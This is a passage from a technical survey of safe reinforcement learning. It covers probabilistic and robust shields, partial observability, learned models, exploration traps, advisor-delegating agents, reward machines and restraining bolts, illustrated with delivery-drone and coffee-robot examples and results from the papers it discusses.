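As expected, a lower threshold led to fewer crashes during training. More surprisingly, agents allowed some risk learned faster and earned more reward than both the unshielded agent and the agent allowed none. A moderate threshold kept the worst routes out of the search but left the good ones available.

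### How small risks add up

The threshold applies to each decision separately, so it does not limit the total risk. Könighofer and colleagues illustrate this with a path of four steps, from S0 to S4. At each step the agent chooses between action A, which always succeeds, and action B, which leads to a bad state with probability 0.1 and otherwise succeeds. The specification requires the probability of reaching a bad state within the four steps to be at most 0.1. An agent that takes B at most once satisfies it.

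The shield calculates the risk of B assuming that the agent will choose A from then on. This gives 0.1 · 1 + 0.9 · 0 = 0.1 in every state, so with ε = 0.1 the shield allows B every time. An agent that takes B twice has a total risk of 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, and one that takes it all four times has a total risk of 1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.34, more than three times the bound. If the path had 22 steps and the agent took B at each one, the total risk would exceed 90%. Jansen and colleagues had already acknowledged in 2020 that, under their shield, a series of bad choices could violate the specification with high probability.

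Könighofer and colleagues ask what a shield should do if the agent wants to take B in S1, and they compare three answers:

- **Allow it.** The agent can still satisfy the specification by choosing A from now on. This shield needs no memory and is easy to compute, but the total risk can exceed the bound.
- **Allow it only if the agent did not take B in S0.** This keeps the total within the bound. But such shields are hard to compute and tend to be conservative, because they hold past risks against the agent even when nothing went wrong.
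- **Never allow it.** This works here, but in general it can leave the agent with no permitted action even when safe policies exist.

They chose to allow it, by analogy with absolute shields, which also check only whether the agent can stay safe from now on. The choice depends on whether a risk that has passed without harm should still count. For an agent that has reached S1, B is no more dangerous than it was in S0. But a bound on the whole flight covers every drone that takes off, and if they all take B four times, about a third will crash. An operator who has promised a maximum crash rate therefore needs a shield that tracks the risk already taken.

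### Shields that remember

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) defines a shield as a function that takes the agent's history and proposed choice and returns either that choice or a replacement. The history contains the states and actions so far, along with the probability with which the agent chose each action, because many trained agents choose partly at random.

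Their "optimistic" shield keeps a running total of the risk the agent has incurred. Each choice adds

(probability of getting this far) × (lowest achievable risk after the choice − lowest achievable risk before it).

The safest action adds nothing to the total. The shield accepts an action as long as the total does not exceed the bound minus the lowest achievable risk at the start. In the four-step example, taking B in S0 adds 0.1, which brings the total to this limit. Taking B again in S1 would add 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so the shield blocks it.

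The "pessimistic" shield starts from the highest possible risk and gives the agent credit for safe choices. Always taking B carries a risk of 0.344, so the agent must earn 0.244 of credit before the shield allows B. Choosing A in S0, S1 and S2 earns 0.073, 0.081 and 0.090, which add up to the required 0.244. The pessimistic shield therefore allows B only in the last step, whereas the optimistic one allows it once, at any point.

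Both shields satisfy the specification here if the agent does not randomise, because there is only one path to keep track of. The specification is harder to satisfy when paths branch. In another example from Heck and colleagues, chance sends the agent to a left room or a right room with equal probability. Each room has a harmless action and a fatal one, and the bound on the total risk is 0.5. The agent satisfies the bound if it would take the fatal action in just one room, but not if it would take it in both.

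Suppose the agent is in the left room and tries to take the fatal action. The shield cannot determine what the agent would have done in the right room. If the shield blocks the action, it interferes with an agent that would have been harmless in the right room and was therefore within the bound. If it allows the action, it has to block the fatal action in the right room, which interferes with an agent that would have been harmless in the left room.

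Heck and colleagues use this example to prove an impossibility theorem. For every bound strictly between 0 and 1, there is a five-state MDP in which no shield can both keep every agent within the bound (safety) and leave alone every agent that already satisfies it (minimal interference). At a bound of 0, the classical shield from 2017 does both.

The optimistic shield never interferes with an agent that satisfies the bound, but it allows the fatal action in both rooms, for a total risk of 1. The pessimistic shield keeps every agent within the bound by blocking the fatal action in both rooms, which is stricter than necessary.

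A shield is "saturated" if it is safe but would become unsafe if it permitted any further policy. One such shield allows the fatal action only on the left, and another allows it only on the right. Heck and colleagues prove that saturated shields always exist, but they have no algorithm that computes one directly. They approach one gradually, starting with a shield that allows only the safest actions and going through a log of the agent's past choices. They permit a logged choice only if the riskiest policy that the shield would then allow is still within the bound. The order matters because permitting a useless choice early can leave too little of the allowed risk to permit a useful one later.

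The log can also grow while the agent runs under the shield. The shield then blocks a new choice the first time and may allow it from the next episode onwards. It cannot safely start allowing a choice in the middle of an episode. If it did, it would allow the fatal action on whichever side the agent went, which again makes the total risk 1.

Heck and colleagues tested their shields on a slippery corridor, a power-management problem and two drone-delivery grids. In the smaller drone grid, with a bound of 0.2 and an agent trained without regard for safety, the results were:

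| Shield | Probability of a bad outcome | Actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.240 | 100% |
| Absolute (2017) | 0.000 | 21% |
| Per-step threshold | 0.240 | 100% |
| Built from a log, without memory | 0.054 | 24% |
| Built while running, with memory | 0.160 | 54% |
| Built from a log, with memory | 0.200 | 66% |

The per-step shield in the table is a variant of the one by Jansen and colleagues. It sets the risk limit by adding a fixed margin to the lowest achievable risk, whereas the original multiplies that risk by a factor. In these tests the lowest achievable risk was zero, so the original's limit was also zero and it blocked every risky action.

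The shield that remembered the history allowed more than twice the share of actions that the shield without memory did. The guarantee was still restrictive, since the best safe shield blocked a third of the agent's actions even though the unshielded agent exceeded the bound by only four percentage points. With a bound of 0.01, the same shield allowed 22% of actions, barely more than the absolute shield. In the larger drone grid, with a bound of 0.2, the per-step shield allowed 92% of actions, against 74% for the shield built from a log. The per-step shield happened to stay within the bound, but nobody could have relied on that in advance.

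The shields needed modest computing resources. In most cases they came close to their final permissiveness after about 40,000 construction steps. They used less than 500 MB of extra memory and handled at least 700 decisions per second.

### Dividing the risk in advance

A year earlier, *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) had avoided the problem of the two rooms by also requiring the agent to manage a risk budget, which starts at the bound. When the agent picks an action, it assigns a budget to every state the action might lead to. The average of these budgets, weighted by probability, must not exceed the current budget. Each state must also get at least its lowest achievable risk, so a bad state always gets a budget of 1.

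In the four-step example, an agent with a budget of 0.1 can take B only if it assigns 0 to the next state, since 0.1 · 1 + 0.9 · 0 = 0.1. With a budget of 0.19, it could take B and have 0.1 left, enough to take B once more. In the example with two rooms, the agent has to divide its budget before it knows which room it will reach. It can assign 1 to the left room and 0 to the right, or the reverse, but not 1 to both.

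This is compatible with the impossibility theorem, which concerns shields that know only the agent's past and its current choice. Here the agent also makes commitments about paths it may never take. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that any policy learned this way stays within the bound over unlimited time. If the lowest achievable risks are known exactly, the best shielded policy also earns as much reward as the best safe policy without a shield. In practice the program approximates these risks. The standard method approaches them from below and might make a state look safer than it is, so the researchers use a method that also gives an upper limit.

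The shield was tested in grid worlds, a data-streaming task and a version of *Pac-Man* with more than 100,000 safety-relevant states and a bound of 1%. The shielded agents kept to the bound throughout training and earned more reward than agents trained with two constrained reinforcement learning methods. Shielded agents learned slightly more slowly than unshielded ones in most tasks, and much more slowly when they had to find a detour around lava. The budget adds to what the agent has to learn, which may account for part of the delay. *ProSh* extends the approach to agents without a model, but its guarantee then depends on the accuracy of a learned risk estimate.

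### When the probabilities are uncertain

All of these guarantees assume that the probabilities in the model are correct. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, require only a set of possible probabilities for each state and action. For example, an engineer might know that the wind pushes the drone off course between 3% and 8% of the time. They call this model a robust MDP and treat it as a game in which the agent picks the actions and an adversary picks the worst probabilities in the sets. The lowest achievable risk becomes

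m(s) = min over actions a of (max over P in the set for s and a of Σ P(s′) · m(s′)).

The agent again divides a risk budget among the possible next states, but the weighted average now has to stay within the current budget for every distribution in the set.

Suppose that action B in the four-step example fails with a probability between 0.05 and 0.15. A shield computed from the midpoint, 0.1, lets the agent take B once, although the true risk could be 0.15. The robust shield must use 0.15, so it does not let the agent choose B with certainty. It does allow B with a probability of up to two thirds, because 0.15 × 2/3 = 0.1.

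They prove that if the true probabilities lie within the sets, every policy the shield permits satisfies the bound. Under some further conditions, the shield is also close to minimally restrictive, because for every policy that is safe in the worst case, it permits one that earns nearly as much reward. When the sets are estimated from data, the guarantee holds with the same confidence as the sets. They used 95% confidence in their experiments, so there was up to a 5% chance that the sets did not contain the true probabilities and the guarantee did not apply.

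The experiments used variants of the streaming task, a grid world with bombs and *Pac-Man*, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state and action. Agents under shields computed from single best estimates often earned high rewards, but frequently broke the safety bound when samples were few or moderate. Agents under the robust shields stayed within the bound. With few samples, the robust shields were so cautious that the agent earned much less, and in one version of *Pac-Man* the sets were at first too wide for any shield to exist. With more data, rewards came close to those under a shield computed from the exact probabilities. Each measurement of safety used only 15 episodes, averaged over three training runs, which is too few to tell a 1% risk from a 3% one, so the evidence that the robust shields are safe is mainly the proof.

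## What if the model behind a shield is wrong, missing or too large?

The proofs in the last two sections are about a model, and they hold in the real environment only if the model covers every danger there. Suppose the delivery drone's map is a month old, and builders have since put up a crane in a cell that the map shows as empty. The labelling function does not label this cell "collision", so the backward computation does not count it as a losing state. The shield lets the drone fly into the crane, even though the computation contains no error.

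A sensor error can have the same effect. Flying east from cell 4A is certain to end in a crash. From 3A the building is one cell further away, so a shield that tolerates small risks may allow "east" there. If the drone is in 4A but its position sensor reports 3A, the shield looks up the risk for 3A and may let the drone fly east and crash.

Könighofer and colleagues point out that a shield can keep an agent out of every state marked "collision" but cannot make a vision system classify an object correctly. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues require a "conformant" model, one that includes every behaviour of the real system that matters for safety. They say engineers must also verify that the perception system's errors stay within known bounds. The methods they survey do not apply without such a model. Engineers often settle for a weaker guarantee,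 which does not count a collision as a violation if another driver made it unavoidable.

### When the agent cannot tell where it is

A shield can allow for poor sensors if its model describes their limits. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) uses a partially observable MDP, in which an observation may fit several states. The shield tracks the belief support, the set of all states the agent might be in. After each action, it collects every state that could follow from any state in the set, then drops those that do not fit the new observation.

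If the drone's position sensor can be off by one cell to either side, a reading of 3A might give the set of possible positions {2A, 3A, 4A}. The shield then blocks "east", because it would be fatal in 4A. The same action has to be safe in every state in the set, rather than a different one in each, and the agent must be able to stay safe afterwards using only what it observes.

The belief support depends on which transitions are possible and not on how likely they are, so nobody has to know the probabilities. Carr and colleagues prove how accurate the list of transitions must be:

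- If the specification only requires the agent to avoid bad states, the rule is the same as for the abstractions of Alshiekh and colleagues: extra transitions are allowed, missing ones are not.
- If the agent must also reach a goal with probability one, the list has to be exactly right. An imaginary transition could make a dead end look like a route to the goal.

The second guarantee also assumes a "fair" agent, one that keeps trying every allowed action in any state it keeps returning to. This guarantee has no time limit. Both results assume that the description of the sensors is correct, so the shield still fails if a camera malfunctions in a way nobody foresaw.

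The experiments used six small grid worlds. In one, a rover with noisy readings of its position and battery had to cross the grid without running out of energy. An episode could contain at most one violation, and these are averages over the six worlds for 5,000 episodes with one learning algorithm:

| Setting | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
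| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield switched off abruptly after 1,000 episodes | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield phased out gradually | 27 | 5 |

Agents given the belief support as an extra input but no shield still made unsafe choices. The belief support summarises where the agent might be now, but not what an action will lead to. The gradual phase-out of the shield suggests that an agent can learn most, but not all, of the caution that a shield enforces.

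The shield sent the rover back to recharge whenever bad luck might otherwise strand it. In very short episodes, the unshielded rover did better by risking being stranded.

### Learning the model during training

Carr and colleagues can do without probabilities because their shield tolerates no risk at all. A shield that tolerates small risks needs to know how small they are. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, estimate the probabilities while the agent trains. They assume that the list of possible transitions is known. The program counts how often each transition occurs, and every 1,000 episodes it updates its estimates and computes a new shield. (The robust shields in the previous section also allow for uncertain probabilities, but their data comes from before training.)

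Most of their estimates are intervals. If an action's risk lies between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, a robust shield uses the 30% figure and blocks the action, while an optimistic shield uses the 10% figure and allows it.

A robust shield can block an action because there is too little data on it, which then prevents the agent from collecting that data. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent bypass the shield on 5% of steps and pick at random from all actions, which gives up the shield's guarantee during training. When they confined exploration to allowed actions instead, the agent missed better routes in two of the five test environments.

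Only one of the three methods compared for estimating the probabilities comes with a statistical guarantee that all the true probabilities lie within its intervals, at a chosen confidence level (90% in the experiments). That method also needs the most data, and its intervals sometimes stayed too wide to be useful. The default method narrows its intervals faster but has no such guarantee.

In one environment, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding road with a risk of slipping. The final policy was unsafe in 40.1% of episodes without a shield and in none with the default adaptive shield. In another, the agent collects rewards near a gravity well. The policy crashed in 99.2% of episodes without a shield, about 4% with the adaptive shield, and 4.5% with a shield computed from the true probabilities. However, the agent's average reward was only 8.3 with the adaptive shield,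 compared with 19.9 with the shield that used the true probabilities.

In an aircraft-avoidance task, the final policy was unsafe in 8.3% of episodes, although the shield's threshold was 5%. The shield rarely found an action under the threshold and mostly fell back on the least risky ones it had found. A shield can also fail by not looking far enough ahead. On the two roads, which take 100 steps to travel, a shield that looked ahead 75 steps or fewer let the agent choose the dangerous one, and the final policy was again unsafe in 40.1% of episodes.

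### Planning around the shield

*Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) also uses a learned model, but safety does not depend on it. Dyna-Q, a learning algorithm, records what each action led to and trains on steps simulated from those records as well as on real ones. The shield relies on a second model, supplied in advance, that lists the possible transitions, and on a safety controller that has at least one safe action for every state it covers.

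Before each action, the program checks whether the agent's current policy would stay safe for the next N steps. If not, it copies the agent's estimates of future reward for the nearby states. It then simulates actions from those states, with the shield correcting any unsafe actions, and updates the copy. The agent uses the updated estimates to choose its next action, and the shield checks that action before the agent carries it out.

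Jin and colleagues prove that the agent never violates the specification if it starts in a state the safety controller covers. The proof assumes that the supplied model has exactly the same transitions as the real environment. Errors in the learned model can make the agent slow but not unsafe.

In one test, an agent trained in a small grid world, and then four new obstacles appeared across its usual route. Without a shield, the agent crashed. An ordinary shield that replaced unsafe actions with "stop" left the agent permanently stuck in front of the obstacles. With N = 1, the predictive shield led the agent around them on a route that was on average 6% longer than the shortest one. Each step took 1.15 seconds to compute with N = 1 and 1.76 seconds with N = 2.

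Moving obstacles are harder. An obstacle that can move one cell per step could be in any of 25 cells after three steps, which is more than half of either grid that Jin and colleagues used. A shield that has to keep the agent out of all those cells leaves it little room to move.

### How large the model can be

Many of the models in these experiments are small. The partially observable worlds had between 37 and 5,976 states, and their shields took between 2 and 167 seconds to compute. The environments with learned probabilities had between 202 and 2,000 states. Könighofer and colleagues write that the best current methods handle billions of states, citing the *Pac-Man* work by Jansen and colleagues, who could handle models of that size only by checking them in pieces. Könighofer and colleagues add that real applications may need far more states.

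Each quantity added to the model multiplies the number of states, so ten quantities with ten possible values each give ten billion states. Designers therefore leave out whatever does not affect safety. For the delivery drone, Könighofer and colleagues suggest leaving out the temperature and the destination. This saves a lot of computation, but it can also make the model wrong. Cold weather drains batteries, so a shield that has to keep the drone's battery above a reserve might need the temperature.

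Continuous quantities such as position and speed add another difficulty. Krasowski and colleagues report that one exact method, Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs reachability analysis, is infeasible for systems with more than four such quantities. A quadrotor that moves only in a vertical plane has six: two coordinates, a tilt angle, and the speed at which each changes. Other methods can handle more by approximating the reachable states with simple shapes.

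### Running the shield only where it is needed

A shield can also be too slow to run at every step. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reduce the computation by first working out where the trained policy is safe without a shield. They trained more than 250 agents on each of two navigation tasks and selected the five best for each. In the simpler task, *Particle World*, none of the five collided with anything in 100 trials, but a verification program found situations in which each would choose an unsafe action. In further runs their collision rates were between 0.2% and 0.6%, low enough to miss in 100 trials.

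A full shield prevented these collisions, but it had 1,000 formulas to check at every step. It made the agents 31 to 40 times slower, and it changed only 5% to 11% of their actions. The researchers limited its use as follows:

1. A fast program splits the possible inputs to the neural network into regions and estimates by sampling which regions are safe.
2. A slower program, Marabou, tries to prove that the network acts safely everywhere in each apparently safe region. If it finds a counterexample, the region counts as unsafe.
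3. A clustering program merges the unsafe regions, of which there were about 60,000 on average, into fewer and larger ones. Some safe inputs end up among them, which costs time but not safety.
4. While the agent runs, the shield is active only in the unsafe regions.

In *Particle World*, the shield was then active 29% to 45% of the time, and the agents ran 13 to 22 times slower than without a shield. The proofs took 1.4 to 2.3 hours per policy on a cluster with 160 processors. In the second task, robot navigation without a map, the slowdown fell from 4.4–4.8 times to 1.5–3.6 times. Corsi and colleagues skipped the proofs in that task to save time, so the evidence for safety there comes from the sampling estimates.

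The proofs give the same guarantee as a shield that is always on. The guarantee still depends on a correct description of the environment and covers only the network that the program verified. More training would change the network and require new proofs.

### Masking, replacement and projection

Krasowski and colleagues compared how different methods handle unsafe actions. They searched 620 papers and found 47 with methods that guarantee safety during both training and use. Masking is their term for pre-shielding, and replacement and projection are forms of post-shielding. Replacement substitutes a random safe action or one from a fail-safe controller, while projection substitutes the safe action closest to the agent's choice. Replacement was the most common of the three.

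They then tested the three methods on two control tasks, balancing an inverted pendulum and steadying the quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. All the methods used the same set of safe states. The tests covered five learning algorithms, with ten training runs each.

No shielded agent violated the specification, but unshielded agents still did after they had stopped improving. On the quadrotor, replacement gave the highest average reward of the three and interfered least often. Replacement and projection worked better when the agent was also penalized for each unsafe choice, and the penalized agents received more reward than the average unshielded agent. In the 15×9 grid from 2017, however, the best agent had no penalty, so the effect probably depends on the task.

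Projection did worse partly because the closest safe action lies on the edge of the safe set. After a few such corrections, the agent had very few safe actions left. Small rounding errors could also leave the projection problem without a solution. Masking was at a disadvantage because its version for continuous actions could represent the safe actions only as a box centred in the action space, which excluded many safe actions. For tasks with a short list of possible actions, Krasowski and colleagues found masking easy to build and effective. Two stabilisation tasks are weak evidence for a general ranking, so tests on harder problems are needed.

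### Why exploration needs prior knowledge

Every method described so far starts with some knowledge of the environment, if only a list of possible transitions. An agent with no such knowledge has no guarantee of avoiding catastrophe as it explores. Alignment theorists have studied this problem separately. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) illustrates it with two environments. In the first, the agent earns one point per step as long as it takes action a. If it ever takes action b, it falls into a trap, a state in which it earns nothing forever. The second environment swaps a and b.

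The agent does not know which environment it is in and can find out only by acting. If it takes action a on the first step with probability q, it falls into the trap with probability 1 − q in the first environment and q in the second. One of these probabilities is at least 1/2, so no algorithm can keep the risk below 1/2 in both environments. A third action, "wait", would help only if the agent already knew that waiting was safe.

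Theorists measure such losses as regret, the difference between the agent's expected reward and that of the best policy for the environment. To get useful bounds on regret, they usually assume either that there are no traps or that the agent starts afresh after each episode. Kosoy notes that algorithms designed for fresh starts in sufficiently general environments eventually enter every trap they encounter, which is acceptable in a simulator but not for a spacecraft or a surgical robot.

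Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove a broader result that covers all environments a computer program could simulate, including ones where the agent never sees the full state. The value V of a policy is its expected discounted reward from now on, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and V* is the value of the best policy from the same point. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment, V* − V tends to 0 with probability 1. This condition is weaker than it sounds because V* is measured from wherever the agent has ended up. An agent in an inescapable trap counts as optimal, since no policy could do better from there.

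The theorem also assumes "No Heaven": the agent's value in the true environment does not keep coming arbitrarily close to 1, so the agent never reaches a point where it can expect nearly maximal reward from then on. Under this assumption, for any event E, with probability 1 either a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will cause E to happen or E will become inaccessible.

An event remains accessible if a recognisable kind of situation keeps recurring in which some fixed, computable plan of k steps would cause the event with at least a fixed probability ε > 0. Roughly speaking, the agent has to keep trying every plan, because any plan it neglects might lead to a much higher reward. If one of those plans has at least a probability ε of destroying the agent each time, repeatedly trying it will eventually destroy the agent.

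If E is the agent's destruction, the agent will therefore either be destroyed or lose the ability to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an agent with any real power could normally destroy itself. They add that the result holds for all known asymptotically optimal agents even without the No Heaven assumption.

They also criticise the common assumption that an agent can get from any state to any other, and so can recover from every mistake. An algorithm that wrongly assumes a certain kind of random noise often performs only slightly worse than expected, but one that wrongly assumes every mistake is reversible may fail catastrophically.

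A shielded agent avoids the theorem's conclusion by giving up asymptotic optimality. In some possible environments, an action that the shield blocks would lead to the highest reward, and the agent will never find out. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how well the shield's model matches the real environment.

### Asking someone who knows the environment

Kosoy describes two ways to give an agent prior knowledge. People can write it down as a formal specification, as the designers of shields do, or they can take part in the agent's learning. Kosoy prefers the second because much human knowledge is intuitive and hard to formalise.

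Cohen and colleagues designed an agent of the second kind, Mentee, which leaves exploration to a human or other mentor. The more Mentee expects to learn from exploring, the more likely it is to hand over control. They proved that in the long run Mentee performs at least as well as the mentor and that the probability that it hands over control tends to zero. In a simple test environment with irreversible mistakes and a weak mentor, Mentee did better than both the mentor and existing asymptotically optimal agents.

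In Kosoy's version, the agent either acts or delegates each step to an advisor, and it sees what the advisor does. The theorem makes these assumptions:

- There are finitely many states and actions, and the agent knows the reward for each state.
- The agent has a list of N hypotheses about how the environment and the advisor behave, and one of them is true.
- The advisor is "ε-sane": in every state, it never takes an action that lowers the best achievable long-run value, and it takes some long-term optimal action with a probability greater than ε.
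- The discount factor γ is close enough to 1.

The agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while. It discards hypotheses that have become very unlikely. Before each action, it checks the remaining hypotheses. If the advisor would never take the action under at least one of them, the agent delegates to the advisor instead.

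Kosoy proves that the regret, on a scale from 0 to 1, is less than

C · [N⁶ · ln N · (1/ε + |A|) · (t + 1)]^(1/4) · (1 − γ)^(1/4),

where C is a constant, |A| is the number of actions, and t measures how costly a mistake can be if it is not fatal. The number of delegations grows roughly as (1 − γ)^(−1/4). The quantity 1/(1 − γ) is roughly how many steps ahead the agent plans. If it rises from ten thousand to a hundred million, the bound on regret falls by a factor of 10. The agent asks for help about 10 times as often in total, but over 10,000 times as many steps.

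The bound allows a small chance of entering a trap, because the agent might discard the true hypothesis. It is also far from practical, since N⁶ is a trillion with only 100 hypotheses. Unless C is very small, the bound is then informative only if the agent plans more than a trillion steps ahead. The condition on the advisor is strict too. A surgeon with a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal slip would not be sane in Kosoy's sense.

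## How do reward machines differ from shields?

A formal specification can also define an agent's reward. A reward machine is a finite-state machine that reads high-level events and issues rewards according to what has happened so far. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) points out that reinforcement learning usually treats the reward function as a black box, even though somebody had to program it. An agent that can see the structure of that program can learn faster. Like a shield, a reward machine relies on an automaton and a labelling function, but it leaves every action available to the agent.

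### Coffee without breakages

Their main example is a robot in an office laid out as a grid. It has to fetch coffee and take it to an office, and it breaks any decoration it steps on. The simplest kind of reward machine has four parts:

- a finite set U of machine states, including a starting state u₀;
- a set F of terminal states, which end the episode;
- a function δᵤ that gives the next machine state for each state in U and each label (the set of events that have just occurred);
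- a function δᵣ that gives a reward for each state in U and each label.

The machine for the coffee task needs two states besides the terminal ones:

| Machine state | Event | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ (no coffee yet) | Decoration broken | End of episode | 0 |
| u₀ | Coffee reached | u₁ | 0 |
| u₀ | Anything else | u₀ | 0 |
| u₁ (carrying coffee) | Decoration broken | End of episode | 0 |
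| u₁ | Office reached | End of episode | 1 |
| u₁ | Anything else | u₁ | 0 |

An ordinary reward function cannot reward the robot only for bringing coffee to the office if the environment's state is just the robot's position. Stepping into the office should earn 1 point if the robot has been to the coffee machine and nothing otherwise, but the step looks the same in both cases. The robot has a similar problem in the corridor, where the right direction depends on whether it has the coffee.

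The solution is to treat the pair (s, u) as the state, where s is the robot's position and u is the machine state. The reward then depends only on the current pair, the action and the next pair, so the Markov property holds again and any standard learning algorithm works. The grid has 108 squares, so the robot learns over 216 pairs.

A reward machine with one state can express any ordinary reward function. With more states it can also handle sequences, loops and conditions, but its memory is finite. For example, it cannot base a reward on the number of visits to a room if that number has no upper limit.

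### How the structure speeds up learning

The simplest method is to run Q-learning on the pairs. After each step, the algorithm moves its estimate for (s, u) and action a towards

r + γ · max over a′ of q(s′, u′, a′),

where r is the reward and (s′, u′) is the next pair. This works, but it makes no use of what the machine reveals about the task.

Toro Icarte and colleagues' main improvement is counterfactual experiences for reward machines (CRM). After every step, the algorithm computes what the reward and next machine state would have been from each of the other machine states, and it learns from those cases too. If the robot enters the office without coffee, plain Q-learning learns only that the step earned nothing, while CRM also learns that the same step would have earned 1 point with coffee. The extra cases are accurate because the machine state doesn't affect how the robot moves. Toro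 Icarte and colleagues prove that CRM with tabular Q-learning converges to an optimal policy if the agent keeps trying every action in every state.

Reward machines can also be used with a hierarchical method, which learns a separate policy for each transition in the reward machine, such as "get coffee", and a higher-level policy that chooses among them. This method often learns faster at first but can settle on a worse solution. For example, the "get coffee" policy heads for the nearest coffee machine, even when one further away would make the whole trip shorter.

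In the office, CRM quickly learned to perform four tasks optimally, well ahead of plain Q-learning. The gap was larger in a grid world based on the game *Minecraft*, where the agent had to collect materials and make things from them in the right order. The agent seldom reached a reward there by chance, and plain Q-learning made almost no progress.

The methods were also tested on a simulated running robot with six joints, which had to go back and forth between two points as many times as it could in 1,000 steps. By the end of training, it averaged about nine laps with CRM and six with the hierarchical method. The standard algorithm was no better than random after 30 million steps. In another task, where the robot had to run to a single distant point, the hierarchical method did best, and CRM was unreliable because its extra cases rarely contained a reward.

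The extra learning takes computing time. Training on all ten *Minecraft* tasks took 49 minutes with CRM and 62 with the hierarchical method, compared with 1.3 minutes for plain Q-learning.

### Compiling formulas into rewards

Designers do not have to draw the machine by hand. They can write the task as a formula and have a program translate it. The usual language is LTL on finite traces (LTLf), which has the same operators as LTL but applies to sequences that end. The coffee task is

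F(coffee ∧ F office) ∧ G ¬decoration.

The program converts the formula into an automaton that accepts exactly the finite sequences that satisfy it. Adding a reward for reaching an accepting state turns the automaton into a reward machine. For this formula, the result is the machine in the table if the episode ends on delivery. With several formulas, each has its own automaton and reward, and the agent's state includes the current state of every automaton. As with shields, the size of an automaton can be doubly exponential in the length of its formula.

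Toro Icarte and colleagues describe reward machines as a common format into which specifications written in different languages can be translated. Researchers can write one translator for each language and use the same learning algorithms for all of them.

### Discouraging and preventing

The formula for the coffee task includes both a goal and a safety requirement, and the reward machine treats them alike. If the robot breaks a decoration, it loses the point it would have earned, and it can weigh that loss against other things.

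Suppose the floor is slippery, and a shortcut past a decoration saves one step but has a probability p of breaking it. With the discount factor of 0.9 that Toro Icarte and colleagues used, arriving one step later multiplies the value of the delivery by 0.9, and taking the shortcut multiplies it by 1 − p, so an optimal robot takes the shortcut whenever p is below 10%. An absolute shield whose model included the slippery floor would block the shortcut at any p above zero.

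Toro Icarte and colleagues also tested automated reward shaping, which adds small intermediate rewards to encourage progress but can make the rewards look perverse. With shaping, the robot in the coffee task receives 0.9 points for breaking a decoration before it has the coffee, and 1 point for breaking one afterwards. This does not change which policy is best, because the added rewards have a total discounted value of 0.9 whatever the robot does. A robot that breaks a decoration on its first step collects that amount immediately, while a careful one collects it gradually and also earns the reward for delivery. But the careful policy is better only in the long run, and an agent still in training may not have learned this yet.

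| | Reward machine | Shield |
|---|---|---|
| What it changes | The reward | The actions that reach the environment |
| What it needs | A labelling function | A labelling function and an environment model |
| Violations during training | Possible, and the agent learns from them | None for an absolute shield, if the model is right |
| Goals such as "deliver the coffee" | Gives the agent a reason to reach them | Usually can only keep them reachable |
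| What researchers have proved | Some learning methods converge to the policy with the highest expected reward | Every run satisfies the specification, if the model is right |

A designer with a good environment model could use both tools, putting G ¬decoration in a shield and leaving the delivery to a reward machine. Without such a model, the designer could use only the reward machine.

### Restraining bolts

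*Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018) describes a system in which a separate authority imposes requirements on a learning agent. The name comes from a device in *Star Wars* that owners attach to a droid to limit what it can do. The authority writes each requirement as a formula in LTLf, or in a more expressive language called LDLf, and attaches a reward to it. The authority can use its own sensors, but the agent never sees their readings. From the authority, the agent receives only the extra rewards and the current state of the automaton that tracks each formula, which shows its progress on each requirement.

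One example is a robot that serves drinks and snacks at a party. The robot knows where the items and the people are, but it cannot identify guests or remember what they have had. The bolt can, and it requires the robot to serve everyone exactly one drink and one snack, with no alcohol for minors. In a simulation with two guests in fixed places, the robot learned to follow these rules after about a minute of training.

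In the video game *Breakout*, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks, the bolt required the agent to clear the columns from left to right. The same bolt worked for an agent that could only move the paddle and for one that could also shoot.

De Giacomo and colleagues prove that the problem reduces to ordinary reinforcement learning over the agent's own state and the states of the automata. The proof appears to need the unstated assumption that, once those states and the action are known, the bolt's hidden readings don't help predict what happens next. This isn't strictly true in *Breakout*, where the ball's path depends on which bricks are left and only the bolt senses individual bricks, but the agents still learned the task.

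The restraining bolt rewards the agent for compliance but does not prevent it from violating the specification. The agent maximises the sum of this reward and its original reward, so if the original reward is large enough, the best policy may be to ignore the bolt. The authority therefore needs to know roughly how large the agent's other rewards are, but De Giacomo and colleagues leave the choice of scale outside the scope of their paper.

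*Foundations for Restraining Bolts* belongs to research prompted by the urgent need for safety guarantees in machine learning, and it cites *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and alignment papers on off-switches and interruptible agents. It compares the bolt with the shields of Alshiekh and colleagues and states that the bolt does not guarantee compliance during training, or even afterwards. One reason is that an authority can write any formula it likes, including one the agent cannot satisfy. Formally checking a finished policy would require a model of how the agent's actions affect the features the bolt observes, and a shield requires that kind of model from the start.

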